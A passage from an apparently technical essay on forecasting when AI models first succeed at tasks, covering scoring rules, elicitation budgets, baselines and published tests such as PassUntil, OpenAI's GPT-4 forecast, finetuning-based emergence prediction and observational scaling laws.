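| Never predicts success | 4 | 0 | 36 | 36 |
| Selective | 1 | 17 | 26 | 9 |

Constant alarm is the worst policy across all 100 tasks but looks perfect if the researcher scores only the solved ones. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) call this the forecaster's dilemma. They compared a forecaster who had the best possible information with an "extremist" who added 2.5 to every forecast. The extremist's mean squared error was about ten times larger overall (6.96 against 0.67) but smaller on the largest 5% of outcomes (1.61 against 2.12).

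Public attention tends to select forecasts that were followed by a notable event. After an earthquake killed 309 people in L'Aquila in 2009, an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of involuntary manslaughter for failing to warn the public, though the supreme court later acquitted the scientists. A researcher who tests AI forecasts only on abilities that later emerged selects cases in the same way. The test set also has to include tasks on which the next model still failed.

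A scoring rule can emphasise the important outcomes without discarding the rest. Lerch and colleagues discuss weighted scoring rules that remain proper, but their simulations cast doubt on whether these distinguish between forecasts better than an ordinary log score does. *Weighted scoring rules and hypothesis testing* (2016) replies that weighted rules are useful when the researcher cares only about a certain range of outcomes. *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions* (2021) develops a similar method for forecasts that give a single number instead of a probability.

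For a first success, which either happens or doesn't, the cost-weighted rule is easier to explain, but developers and regulators may disagree about the costs. Dimitriadis and colleagues recommend plotting the average score for every *θ* between 0 and 1, so readers can find the score at their own cost ratio. The area under that curve is the mean Brier score, which in effect gives every value of *θ* equal weight. The left end of the curve is most relevant to a researcher who thinks missed successes are much worse than false alarms.

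### How hard the model tried

All these scores treat the result as fixed, but whether a model has succeeded depends on how many attempts it gets. With a true success rate of 0.5%, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰ = 39% in 100 attempts and 99% in 1,000. The same forecast about the same model could therefore be right or wrong depending on the number of attempts. In the five-model example, if the fifth model's true rate is 2%, it would have had only an 18% chance of any success in 10 attempts, so the forecast of zero would probably have looked perfect.

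Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, found success rates of around one in 100,000 in small models that ordinary tests would score at zero. They sampled answers until a set number *r*, usually one or two, had passed, then divided *r* by the total number sampled, *K*, to estimate the success rate. At a rate of one in 100,000, the chance of seeing at least one success is about 0.1% in 100 attempts and 63% in 100,000.

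The simple formula assumes independent attempts with a constant success rate. Applying it to a whole benchmark using the average rate doesn't work, because some tasks are much harder than others. If every problem had a 10% success rate, 32 runs would solve 97% of them. *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, from the research institute Epoch AI, describes 32 runs of OpenAI's GPT-5 on a set of very hard mathematics problems. The share solved at least once grew ever more slowly and appeared to level off below 50%, because extra attempts helped mainly on problems the model could sometimes solve.

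A more recent benchmark shows how much the choice of conditions can matter. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) presents 68 unsolved problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. Models must prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check proofs. Each of five models had one attempt per problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, and the other four models solved none.

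Epoch AI then gave Astra more attempts, with larger budgets and varied setups, and it solved three more problems. Those solutions cost $363 to $1,384 each, above the main test's $300 limit, so none would have counted there. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the main test. Epoch AI kept Astra's official score at 3% and listed the other solutions separately. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 problems had been solved by 29 October 2026, with or without AI. A forecast made in August of how many problems would be solved could be scored against the 2 that Astra solved in the main test, the 5 it solved in all, or the 17 solved by anyone.

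The forecaster therefore has to fix the number of attempts, the budget and the rest of the elicitation in advance. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in their paper on the Erdős benchmark, give every model the same problems and the same budget. For a safety claim, the budget should match what a determined user could spend. A forecast that a model will fail 100 attempts in a row is weak evidence of safety if an attacker can easily make 10,000.

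The threshold for success should also be set before anyone sees the results. When guessing can't succeed, as with a checked proof, one success is enough to show that the success rate is above zero. On 100 four-option questions, a model that guesses will get 33 or more right between 4% and 5% of the time, and there is about a one-in-five chance that at least one of five such models will do so. Accepting 33 as a first success would therefore often mean counting lucky guesses. In the five-model example, a threshold of 5% would turn the fifth model's result into a failure and make the zero forecast correct. A researcher who chooses the threshold or the error measure after seeing the results can often choose which forecast scores best.

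### Baselines

A forecast's score is hard to interpret without a simple method's score for comparison. The most obvious baseline for a first success is "still zero", the prediction that every new model will fail like the old ones. In the example, the rising forecast scores worse than this baseline on RMSE and Brier score. For the log score, the baseline has to use a small positive probability instead of zero.

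Another baseline continues the last trend. Prestwich and colleagues describe its simplest version, which repeats the latest value and is a standard comparison for forecasters in many fields. At the floor, both the latest score and its recent trend are zero, so either version would give the same forecast as "still zero". The baseline becomes useful when it extends a quantity that is already changing, such as the average number of steps that models complete in AISI's simulated network attack. A more complicated method is worth using only if it forecasts better than a straight line through those averages.

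The third baseline is the historical rate at which new models solve previously unsolved tasks:

*h* = tasks solved for the first time by the new generation / tasks unsolved before it.

FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest part of Epoch AI's main mathematics benchmark, is an example. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that models had solved 13 of the 48 problems before GPT-5.2 Pro, which solved four of the remaining 35, or 11%. About 30 problems were still unsolved when GPT-5.4 came out, so the baseline would have predicted between three and four new solutions. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports one new solution from GPT-5.4 Pro and another that appeared only when Epoch AI ran GPT-5.4 ten more times.

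Such rates depend on how thoroughly earlier models were searched for successes. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro, an earlier model, solved six Tier 4 problems in each of two runs but eight across both. With a single run, two of those eight would have stayed in the unsolved group, and a later model could have been credited with solving them first. Errors in the benchmark also affect the rate. During the GPT-5.2 Pro evaluation, Epoch AI found two problems on which earlier models should have been credited but weren't. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) describes a later update that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, so the 11% is a rough figure.

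If no new model has ever solved a task in the group, the historical rate is zero, so using it as the forecast would also incur an infinite log-score penalty if a model then succeeded. One standard correction, Laplace's rule, adds one success and one failure to the record. For 0 out of 68, it gives 1/70, or 1.4%.

A researcher should calculate the historical rate only from results before the cutoff. Dimitriadis and colleagues also plot a constant forecast equal to the event's frequency in the test data. In the five-row table, the event's frequency is 20%, and a constant 20% forecast has a Brier score of 0.16, better than both the zero and rising forecasts. This is a demanding comparison, but no forecaster could have known that frequency in advance.

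Some baselines should be only slightly simpler than the method under test. Besides the flat line, Zhang and colleagues compared their sigmoid with a step function that is constant within each range of compute. On later models, the sigmoid's pinball loss was only about 1% below the step function's. Nearly all of the sigmoid's advantage over the flat line therefore came from taking compute into account rather than from its S-shape.

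When successes are rare, even a clear lead over a baseline may be luck. Serafini and colleagues compared two earthquake forecasts over 10,000 map cells, one giving each cell a chance of 1 in 1,000 and the other 1 in 3,000. They calculated confidence intervals for the difference in scores, which would favour the higher forecast only after more than 12 earthquakes and the lower one only after fewer than two. But the higher forecast predicts only about 10 earthquakes, and the lower one three or four. Even if the higher forecast were exactly right, the test would favour it only about a fifth of the time and would usually find no clear winner. A backtest with one first success provides far less evidence than this comparison.

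## Tests of repeated sampling and finetuning

Researchers have used two methods to look for signs that models scoring zero on a task are getting closer to success. They either let a model attempt the task thousands of times and count its rare successes, or finetune it (train it further on examples of the task) and measure how much finetuning it needs before its score rises. Forecasts based on each method have passed published tests, but most of them looked only a short way ahead, and on several of the tasks the models were already scoring above zero.

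### Counting rare successes

Hu and colleagues call their sampling method PassUntil. It samples until *r* attempts pass, then estimates the pass rate as *r*/*K*, where *K* is the number of attempts made. If fewer than *r* attempts pass, sampling stops after 10,000 attempts on programming problems and 100,000 on other tasks.

The ratio is the maximum-likelihood estimate, the rate that makes the observed number of attempts most probable. With so few passes it is too high on average, because an early lucky pass produces a very high estimate. If the true rate is one in 1,000, *r*/*K* averages about 0.7% for *r* = 1 and 0.2% for *r* = 2. This bias may not affect their main results, which come from HumanEval, OpenAI's set of 164 short Python problems. The rates they print for two of those problems are all multiples of 1/1,600, which is consistent with making a fixed 1,600 attempts per problem rather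 than stopping after *r* passes.

To extrapolate from these rates, they derive a curve from the way loss falls with model size. A model gives a particular answer only if it produces every token of it, so the chance of success is the product of the token probabilities. The loss on each token falls as a power of the number of parameters, *N*. Hu and colleagues assume that one correct answer is much likelier than the others, that the loss on all its tokens falls at the same rate *α*, and that a large enough model would bring it to zero. The token losses then add up to *cN*⁻ᵅ, and the success rate is

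*P* = exp(−*cN*⁻ᵅ).

Taking logarithms twice gives ln(−ln *P*) = ln *c* − *α* ln *N*, a straight line in the logarithm of model size. They call this the task scaling law. The predicted success rate never reaches zero, so under this law a small model that fails every ordinary test still has a success rate, but one too low for those tests to detect. If small models can't do some task at all, the law is wrong for that task and repeated sampling will find no successes.

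Evidence from a single hard problem can be noisy, as one of the two HumanEval problems shows. Models with 0.5, 0.9 and 1.5 billion parameters had pass rates equivalent to 1, 3 and 13 passes in 1,600 attempts. A line through the first two rates predicts 0.45% for the 1.5-billion model, but the actual rate was 0.81%. If the 0.5-billion model had passed twice instead of once, the prediction would have been 0.27%.

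### The forecast for a 2.4-billion-parameter model

Hu and colleagues trained two series of seven models each, one on code and the other on a mixture of code and other text. The models in each series ranged from 0.03 to 2.4 billion parameters and were trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. The researchers fitted their curves to the six smaller models in a series and predicted the score of the largest. Training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, so the held-out model took about 7 × 10²⁰ FLOP, only 2.5 times as much as the largest fitted model.

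Hu and colleagues compared two ways of fitting. The whole-benchmark fit averages the success rates over all problems and fits one line. The per-problem fit uses a separate line for each problem and averages the predictions, since an easy problem may be close to 100% while a hard one is still close to zero. Many hard problems had too few passes to fit a line. For those, they predicted the held-out model's loss on the reference answer and converted it to a success rate, using the relation between loss and success on easier problems.

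| Task (series) | Actual score | Whole-benchmark fit | Per-problem fit | Relative error of per-problem fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (1) | 5.990% | 6.550% | 5.987% | −0.05% |
| HumanEval (2) | 4.279% | 5.191% | 4.402% | +2.9% |
| Date Understanding (2) | 0.346% | 0.377% | 0.352% | +1.7% |
| Emoji Movie (2) | 0.261% | 0.238% | 0.311% | +19.3% |

The 0.05% error given in the paper's abstract is the smallest of the four and amounts to 0.003 percentage points. Even with 1,600 attempts at each of the 164 problems, the measured score could have a standard error of nearly 0.05 percentage points, so a match this close is partly luck. The errors of 2% to 3% on two other forecasts are still good. On Emoji Movie, where the model names a film from a row of emojis, the simpler fit was more accurate.

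None of the four was a forecast of a first success. The HumanEval models' success rates had already risen from near zero, and the model with 0.2 billion parameters passed the easier of the two problems 35% of the time. On the other two tasks, even the held-out model's success rate was still close to zero. The test sets had only 47 questions about dates and 41 about films, so an ordinary test with one answer per question would most likely have scored the 2.4-billion-parameter model at zero on both. The forecasts did show that success rates far below 1% can follow a trend, and that the trend can continue for another factor of 2.5 in compute.

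Lucky answers can also distort measurements of such low rates. Hu and colleagues removed nine of the original 50 film questions because the titles were common words, such as "It", which a model can produce by accident. Multiple-choice tests are unsuitable because correct guesses would hide any improvement of a few parts in 100,000.

### Where the sampling trend breaks

Hu and colleagues also sampled eight tasks in which the model has to infer an odd rule from four examples, such as rewriting a date with exclamation marks. On three of the eight, one or both of the smallest models never passed, even with up to 100,000 attempts per question. PassUntil made lower pass rates measurable on these tasks, but those models' rates were still too low to produce usable points for the fit.

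On the other five, success rates rose increasingly fast, and the double logarithm curved away from a straight line. A straight line fitted to the small models would therefore have underpredicted the large models' success rates. Hu and colleagues call this pattern accelerated emergence. They fitted curves to it after the fact and state that they did not forecast it.

Their suggested explanation is that a model can contain several mechanisms for the same task, and its success rate follows the best of them. They prove that the more familiar explanation, a task with many steps, would make progress slow down instead, because the hardest step becomes the bottleneck. In an invented example, one mechanism succeeds at a rate of exp(−8*N*⁻⁰·¹) and another at exp(−10*N*⁻⁰·⁸), where *N* is the number of parameters in billions. In models with 0.1 and 1 billion parameters, the first mechanism does better,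 with success rates of about one in 24,000 and one in 3,000. A forecaster extrapolating from these rates would predict 0.17% at 10 billion parameters, but the true rate is 20% because the second mechanism does better at that size.

This test also doesn't show whether larger models would follow the straight line. Berti and colleagues point out that it stopped at 2.4 billion parameters, while emergence is most prominent in larger models.

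Cost also limits the method. Generating a short Python function 10,000 times is cheap, but 100,000 attempts at an Erdős problem would cost up to $30 million at the $300 limit Epoch AI set for each attempt.

### OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4

Earlier in 2023, OpenAI, in *GPT-4 Technical Report*, had described a similar forecast with a far longer lead. It predicted GPT-4's success on HumanEval problems from models that each used no more than a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The curve has nearly the same form as the task scaling law, with training compute *C* in place of parameters:

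−mean(ln *P*) = *αC*⁻ᵏ.

Here *P* is the pass rate on one problem, and the mean is over a chosen set of problems. If a model never solves a problem, its pass rate on that problem is zero, and the logarithm of zero would make the whole mean infinite. OpenAI therefore analyzed only problems and models for which every model solved every problem at least once, given a large number of samples.

This restriction excludes problems that no small model could solve, which are the ones that matter for forecasting a first success. The small models may have had very low pass rates, and a single attempt might have failed, but OpenAI knew before making the forecast that each of them could solve each problem. So the forecast was about how fast an already observed success rate would grow.

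OpenAI also set aside the 15 hardest of the 164 problems and divided the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. It published the curve for the third-easiest group, where the prediction was very accurate. It reports that its predictions for the other groups were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems.

OpenAI recorded the predictions before GPT-4 had finished training, using only information available before training began. This was close to a preregistered forecast, although OpenAI published the predictions only with the results. It did not publish the size or compute of any of the models, so outsiders can't repeat the analysis.

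### Later tests with more attempts

Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, took up this approach with open models and a proper backtest. They used checkpoints from eight Pythia models, an open family with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. Each checkpoint made many attempts at 128 problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics questions, and 128 from MATH, a set of competition problems. The score was pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, and the curve was

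−ln(pass@*k*) = *E*₀ + *C*₀*C*⁻ᵅ,

with separate constants for each *k*. The researchers fitted it to every checkpoint below a compute cutoff, predicted the fully trained 12-billion model (about 2 × 10²² FLOP), and then moved the cutoff upwards and repeated the test.

The GSM8K forecasts for one attempt and for 100 attempts became reliable once the strongest checkpoint in the fit had at least a hundredth of the target's compute. The forecasts for 10,000 attempts required a checkpoint within a factor of about 30 of the target's compute. When the fit included only smaller checkpoints, the errors grew and the fitted constants became unstable. These gaps in compute are much larger than the factor of 2.5 in the PassUntil test but at most a tenth of OpenAI's.

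The error settled at about 10% for both one attempt and 100 attempts, but this is an error in the logarithm of the pass rate. If the true pass rate were 2%, a forecast with that error would be 1.4% or 3.0%. That is accurate enough for many purposes, but the difference could matter a lot to someone counting dangerous successes over thousands of attempts.

The fitted constants also show how much such a forecast depends on one way of training. The term *E*₀ doesn't shrink with compute, so it caps the pass rate at e^(−*E*₀). For single attempts at GSM8K, the fitted value was about 2, which implies a cap of about 14% at any amount of compute, yet models from other families have long since solved most of GSM8K. With 100 attempts or more, the term was close to zero on GSM8K and the cap disappeared, but on MATH it was still about 0.45 at 10,000 attempts, which caps the pass rate at 64%.

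Schaeffer and colleagues tested two alternatives to the plain compute curve. A curve that treats parameters and training tokens separately fitted the smaller models more closely but did not predict the largest any better. Another curve used the probability that a model gives to the reference solutions. On GSM8K, its constants stayed almost the same even when the fitted models had 100,000 times less compute than the target, yet its forecasts were no more accurate overall. On MATH, its exponent was steady over only two orders of magnitude of compute, compared with three for the plain compute curve. To use this curve for an unbuilt model, a forecaster would also have to predict the probability that the model will give to the reference solutions.

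Another weakness of GSM8K for this purpose is that its answers are numbers, which a model can guess. Snell and colleagues note that always giving the most common answer in the training set scores 2.6% on the test set. Over 10,000 attempts, a model will get many answers right by chance, so part of what looks like a faint ability may be guessing. Programs that must pass several tests are harder to get right by luck.

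*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) also tests extrapolation on HumanEval. It fits a joint curve in compute and number of attempts to training runs below 6 × 10²¹ FLOP with up to 32 attempts, then checks the curve on held-out results. In a related comparison, a power law's average error in the single-attempt pass rate was 1.7 points on HumanEval and 1.5 points on LBPP, a harder set of Python problems. The corresponding relative errors, 5% and 13%, imply pass rates of roughly a third and a tenth. These results are useful evidence about models that can already program, but they come from pass rates well above zero.

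Other work tries to reduce the number of samples needed. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) estimates success over very many attempts from a total of 10,000 samples. It extrapolates across attempts by the same model, so it can estimate what a persistent user might achieve today but not how the next model will perform.

*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) explains why even this shorter step depends on the hardest problems. On any one problem, −ln(pass@*k*) shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts. The benchmark average improves more slowly, as a power law, because it includes a long tail of problems with tiny success rates. A forecaster who extends the average is therefore assuming something about problems the model has rarely or never solved.

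### Finetuning models that fail

Snell and colleagues use a different signal, the effect of finetuning on the emergence point. They found that finetuning moves this point towards weaker models, and that more finetuning data moves it further. A weak model that scores at the floor with a few worked examples in its few-shot prompt may score above it after training on several hundred. They measure how the emergence point moves with the amount of data to estimate where it would be with almost none.

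1. Take several checkpoints of a model that is too weak for the task, and record the pretraining loss *L* of each.
2. Finetune copies of each checkpoint on different amounts of task data, *D*, from the full training set down to a small fraction of it.
3. Test all the copies and fit one formula to all their scores together: Perf = *A* · max(*E*(*D*) − *L*, 0) + *B*, where *E*(*D*) = *k* · (log *D*)ᵅ + *C*.
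4. Set *D* to the number of worked examples in the few-shot prompt. *E*(*D*) is then the predicted emergence point for a model with no finetuning.

The formula in step 3 is the bent line from before, except that the bend now moves with *D*. If *k* = 0.01, *α* = 2 and *C* = 1.8, with natural logarithms, then after finetuning on 5,000 examples the bend is at a loss of 2.53, and any checkpoint with a lower loss scores above the floor. With 500 examples the bend is at 2.19, and with five it is at 1.83. A forecaster whose best model has a loss of 2.1 can observe the first two bends but not the third, and forecasts the third by extending the curve down to five examples.

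The results that matter most come from the smallest amounts of finetuning data that still raise a model's score above the floor, usually a few hundred examples, because these are closest to the few-shot case. Snell and colleagues therefore weight each result in inverse proportion to *D*. They also finetune on two random samples of each size to reduce noise. Adding the few-shot scores to the fit, with an extra constant for the small gain from learning trivial patterns such as the most common answer, made little difference.

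Unlike PassUntil, this method works on multiple-choice tests, because it doesn't need to detect tiny success rates. But it needs access to the model's weights and training examples.

### The test on four benchmarks

Snell and colleagues tested the method on OpenLLaMA, an open reproduction of Meta's LLaMA models. They fitted it on six to nine checkpoints of the 3-billion-parameter (3B) model and held out the 7B and 13B models. The benchmarks were MMLU, GSM8K, CommonsenseQA (multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge) and CoLA (judging whether a sentence is grammatical). It was already known that the larger models succeed on all four, so the test could not show whether the method gives false alarms.

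The researchers found the actual emergence point by fitting a bent line to the few-shot scores of all three models. A forecast passed if it came within 0.1 nats of that point, and all four forecasts passed.

| Benchmark | Predicted (nats) | Actual (nats) | Error | 90% range of forecast | Longest lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 1.855 | 1.814 | 0.041 | 1.825–1.869 | 4.3× |
| GSM8K | 2.006 | 1.984 | 0.022 | 1.813–2.003 | 3.9× |
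| CoLA | 1.769 | 1.833 | 0.064 | 1.712–1.804 | 2.3× |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.830 | 1.827 | 0.003 | 1.781–1.843 | 1.9× |

The errors come from fits to all the 3B checkpoints. To measure the leads, Snell and colleagues ran a further test, removing the latest checkpoints one at a time to see how early the method could still pass. The lead is the compute of the earliest checkpoint above the floor divided by the compute of the strongest checkpoint in the earliest fit that passed.

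Lower loss means a stronger model, so on three benchmarks the forecast put emergence slightly too early. On CoLA, models began to succeed before the method predicted. This error was the largest of the four, and it was in the more dangerous direction for a safety forecast.

The 90% ranges were too narrow, since the actual point fell outside them on two of the four benchmarks, MMLU and CoLA. If the ranges had been right and the tests independent, two or more misses in four would happen only about 5% of the time. Four benchmarks are too few to establish a pass rate.

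A partial replication in the same paper went better. Snell and colleagues repeated the MMLU forecast with OpenLLaMA V2, a series with different training data, and measured the loss of both series on the same text. The errors were 0.028 nats for the old series and 0.007 for the new one, and both actual points fell inside the 90% ranges. The method also correctly predicted that V2 would rise above the floor at a higher loss than the old series.

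### How much an error of 0.1 nats allows

A tolerance of 0.1 nats is less strict than it sounds, because loss changes slowly with compute. Snell and colleagues list losses for Meta's LLaMA 2 models, which were all trained on the same number of tokens, so their training compute is proportional to their size. The loss falls from 1.75 nats at 7B to 1.50 at 70B, or 0.25 nats for ten times the compute. At that rate, a difference of 0.1 nats corresponds to a factor of 10⁰·⁴, or about 2.5, in compute. Going from 13B to 34B lowers the loss by exactly 0.1 nats and takes 2.6 times the compute.

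A forecast could therefore be off by a factor of about 2.5 in compute, in either direction, and still pass. This margin is larger than the whole lead on CommonsenseQA and CoLA, and more than half the lead on the other two benchmarks. The conversion is rough because OpenLLaMA's losses come from other models and other text, but only a large error in it would change the comparison.

A simple baseline is to skip finetuning and always predict emergence 0.1 nats beyond the strongest model so far. This forecast passes whenever the true distance is between zero and 0.2 nats, or up to 6.3 times the compute. At the longest leads in the table, the first checkpoint above the floor took 1.9 to 4.3 times the compute, and the emergence point can't be beyond that checkpoint. On this conversion, the baseline would have passed on all four benchmarks.

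The fits to all the 3B checkpoints were more accurate than the tolerance required, with errors of about a factor of 1.0 on CommonsenseQA, 1.2 on GSM8K, 1.5 on MMLU and 1.8 on CoLA. These figures are better evidence for the method than the four passes.

The lead on GSM8K depends on which fit it is measured from. The forecast passed with none, one or two of the latest checkpoints removed, failed with three removed, and passed again with four. Snell and colleagues measure the lead from the fit with four removed. They attribute the failure to noise, which is reasonable because its error was 0.110 nats, barely over the limit. But a forecaster couldn't have known in advance which fits to trust. If the lead is instead measured from the fit with two removed, the last one before the failure, the strongest fitted checkpoint had seen 629 billion tokens rather than 210 billion, and the lead shrinks from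 3.9 to 1.3 times.

The failures on other benchmarks were much larger. On CommonsenseQA, removing only the last checkpoint raised the error from 0.003 to 0.985 nats. On MMLU, the error was 0.076 nats with two checkpoints removed, 0.664 with three and 2.308 with four. The method's uncertainty range was little help in detecting such failures. In the CommonsenseQA failure, 90% of the sampled forecasts had errors between 0.858 and 1.800 nats, so even the low end of that range was far from the correct value.

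The choice of finetuning examples mattered as much. When Snell and colleagues fitted only the first of their two random samples, the forecast passed on GSM8K but failed on the other three benchmarks, with an error of 1.557 nats on CommonsenseQA. When they fitted only the second, it passed on all four. Using both samples is a sensible way to reduce noise, and a forecaster could use more. But a researcher who had drawn only one sample could have reported either one pass or four without cherry-picking.

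Pretraining also involves luck, which more finetuning samples can't average out. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* examines ten versions of each Pythia model that differ only in their random seed. At 160 million and 410 million parameters, all ten versions learned a simple repetition task, but at different points in training. Snell and colleagues had one training run for each OpenLLaMA model, so we can't tell from the checkpoints they fitted or the emergence point they scored against how much another seed would have changed the result.

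### The forecast for APPS

The four benchmarks were easy by the standards of 2024, so Snell and colleagues also applied the method to APPS, a set of difficult programming problems. They finetuned the 7B, 13B and 70B LLaMA 2 models. Without finetuning, the two smaller models solved 0.04% of the problems and the largest solved 0.16%, and they treated these scores as the floor. Finetuning again moved the emergence point towards weaker models.

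The method predicted emergence about 0.15 nats beyond the 70B model. Snell and colleagues used a curve fitted to LLaMA 2's losses to convert this to about 325 billion parameters, with a 90% range of roughly 250 to 500 billion. When they estimated the uncertainty by refitting the formula to random resamples of the data, the range widened to 225 to 830 billion.

With the number of training tokens unchanged, a model with 325 billion parameters would take 4.6 times the compute of the 70B model. That is slightly beyond the longest lead at which the method had passed, and this prediction was for a much harder task, with only three models in the fit. The tolerance of 0.1 nats would also have been very generous here. If the same loss curve is extended, emergence anywhere between roughly 100 billion and 1.1 trillion parameters would have counted as a success.

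In the same scores, the success rate rose fourfold between 13B and 70B. The bent-line fit includes that rise in the floor, whereas PassUntil's task scaling law uses it to extrapolate. A line through the two rates predicts a score of about 0.5% at 325 billion parameters. Two such small scores are weak evidence for that prediction, but models smaller than the predicted emergence point of 325 billion can still solve some problems, as the 70B model did.

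Snell and colleagues warn that finetuning may work less well for AI agents, which have to combine many skills in one task. Forecasting performance on an attack like AISI's 32-step simulation would require a large set of worked examples of such attacks, and training on a few hundred of them might not raise a weak model's score above the floor. APPS is the closest of the five benchmarks to this kind of difficulty, but its forecast remains untested. Testing it would require a larger LLaMA 2 model with the same training data. Meta never released one, and it trained its later models on different data.

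## Predictions tested on models released later

Most forecasts are easier to test than the one for APPS. Developers release new models every few months and usually publish benchmark scores with them, so a forecaster can record a prediction and check it against later scores without training a model. Forecasts tested this way have been fairly accurate on benchmarks where scores were already rising. Their largest errors came from underestimating new models.

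### Predicting one score from others

Training compute predicts ability poorly across developers, because some get much more ability than others from the same number of FLOP. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto instead use a model's scores on eight standard benchmarks. They collected scores for 77 models from 21 families on tests such as MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval, and condensed them with principal component analysis. This technique finds the weighted sum of the eight scores that varies most from model to model, called the first principal component. It then finds the weighted sum that captures as much of the remaining variation as possible, and so on.

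The first component explained nearly 80% of the variation among the models, and the first three explained about 97%. All eight benchmarks have positive weights in the first component, the largest being 0.55 for GSM8K and 0.45 for MMLU, so it works as a measure of general ability. The second mainly reflects mathematics and coding, and the third programming. To predict the score *Y* on some other task, Ruan and colleagues fit a sigmoid,

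*Y* = σ(*β*₁*S*₁ + *β*₂*S*₂ + *β*₃*S*₃ + *α*),

where *S*₁, *S*₂ and *S*₃ are the model's three components. The fit chooses *α* and the *β*s for each task. For a set of questions in Persian, the three *β*s were 2.86, 3.18 and −0.19, and *α* was −5.26. A model with all three components at zero, the average of the fitted models, should therefore score about 0.5%. If its first component rises to 1, the prediction rises to 8%.

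For the main test, they set the cutoff at 8.4 × 10²² FLOP, the training compute of the smallest Llama 2 model. This left 47 models in the fit and 30 to predict. They calculated the components from the 47 weaker models alone and applied the same weights to the other 30. They predicted performance on four tasks that Wei and colleagues had listed as emergent, all from BIG-bench, a large collection of tests.

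The table gives root-mean-square errors in percentage points, calculated from the squared errors in the paper. "Compute" is a baseline that fits one sigmoid to training compute. The last two columns come from a later version of the test, which adds 20 models released after the paper first appeared.

| Task | Compute | Other scores | Compute, with later models | Other scores, with later models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
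| Unscrambling words | 11 | 5 | 11 | 6 |
| Questions in Persian | 10 | 4 | 14 | 6 |
| Three-digit subtraction | 27 | 13 | 25 | 11 |
| Two-digit multiplication | 33 | 11 | 35 | 10 |

On the original held-out models, the forecasts based on other scores had less than half the error of the compute forecasts on every task. The compute baseline was fairly easy to beat because it assumes that every developer gets the same ability from the same compute. When Ruan and colleagues fitted compute curves within a single model family, the forecasts were accurate on one of two tasks for Alibaba's Qwen1.5 and one of two for Meta's older OPT models.

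The models used in the fit were weak at these tasks, but some scored above the floor. The fitted curves predict that a Llama 2 model with exactly the cutoff amount of compute would score about 2% on the Persian questions, 9% on the word puzzles and 16% to 18% on the two arithmetic tasks. The test therefore shows that forecasters can use the start of a rise in scores to predict the rest of it, which is easier than forecasting a first success.

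The method also depends on whether the standard benchmarks measure the relevant skill. On another task, writing words in the phonetic alphabet, its error was about 31 points, no better than that of a curve based only on parameter count. Ruan and colleagues suggest that their benchmarks may not cover this skill well. A forecaster interested in network attacks would have to ask whether benchmarks of general knowledge and school mathematics cover the skills those attacks require.

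### How the cutoff changed the result

The arithmetic results in the table use a cutoff of about 2.1 × 10²² FLOP, a quarter of the usual one. Ruan and colleagues lowered it because many of the models fitted under the usual cutoff were already close to perfect at arithmetic, which they judged made the forecast trivial. They also removed GSM8K from the predictors, because a model that can solve its word problems can usually do arithmetic.

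Ruan and colleagues had a sensible reason for lowering the cutoff, and doing so made the test harder. But they lowered it after seeing the scores, and the change affected which method predicted better. With the usual cutoff, the compute baseline predicted three-digit subtraction with an error of about 5 points, compared with 18 for their method, which is based on other scores. With the lower cutoff, the errors were 27 and 13. They published both sets of results and concluded that their method still did better with the usual cutoff, which is true for three of the four arithmetic tasks.

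The number of components mattered even more. With one or two components, the error on subtraction was 60 points, far worse than the compute baseline. It fell to 13 with three and rose to 22 with four. Ruan and colleagues chose three because that number captured 97% of the variation and worked best in most of their experiments, but a forecaster wouldn't have had the results of those experiments.

The fitted formula for subtraction helps explain this instability. It gives a very large weight to XWinograd, a test of multilingual ability. For a model predicted to get 16% of the subtractions right, a score 5 points higher on XWinograd, with all other scores unchanged, would raise the prediction to 51%. Multilingual ability is unlikely to matter that much for subtraction. The fit probably couldn't identify which other scores were relevant because it included too few models that could subtract.

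Ruan and colleagues varied the cutoff in small steps, holding out from 60% down to 5% of the models, to check that their conclusion didn't depend on one cutoff. They repeated this for all four tasks, splitting the models first by compute and then by score. Over the whole range of cutoffs, predictions from three components had a lower total error than predictions from compute in seven of the eight cases, though in one of the seven the difference was only about 2%. In the eighth case, the Persian questions split by compute, the total error with three components was more than twice that with compute.

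### Formulas published in advance

In May 2024, Ruan and colleagues published their fitted formulas and promised to check them on new models after four months. By 1 September they had 20, including Alibaba's Qwen2-72B and Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained with about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 450 times the cutoff. Adding the new models changed the errors of the score-based forecasts by less than 2 points on each task (see table).

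This test is better evidence than the original split, because the number of components, the arithmetic cutoff and every coefficient were fixed before these models came out. The forecasts got worse on one other task, GSM8K without step-by-step reasoning, where the error rose from about 3 points to 5. Ruan and colleagues describe this as "a bit off", but the error was still lower than the baseline's.

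The researchers also tested their method on three harder benchmarks that had recently joined the Open LLM Leaderboard. Its errors were 3 to 5 points, compared with 5 to 16 for predictions based on compute, but the researchers had to fit new curves and did not preregister them. They chose only benchmarks on which some existing models already had non-trivial scores, and set the cutoffs so the fit would include enough of those models.

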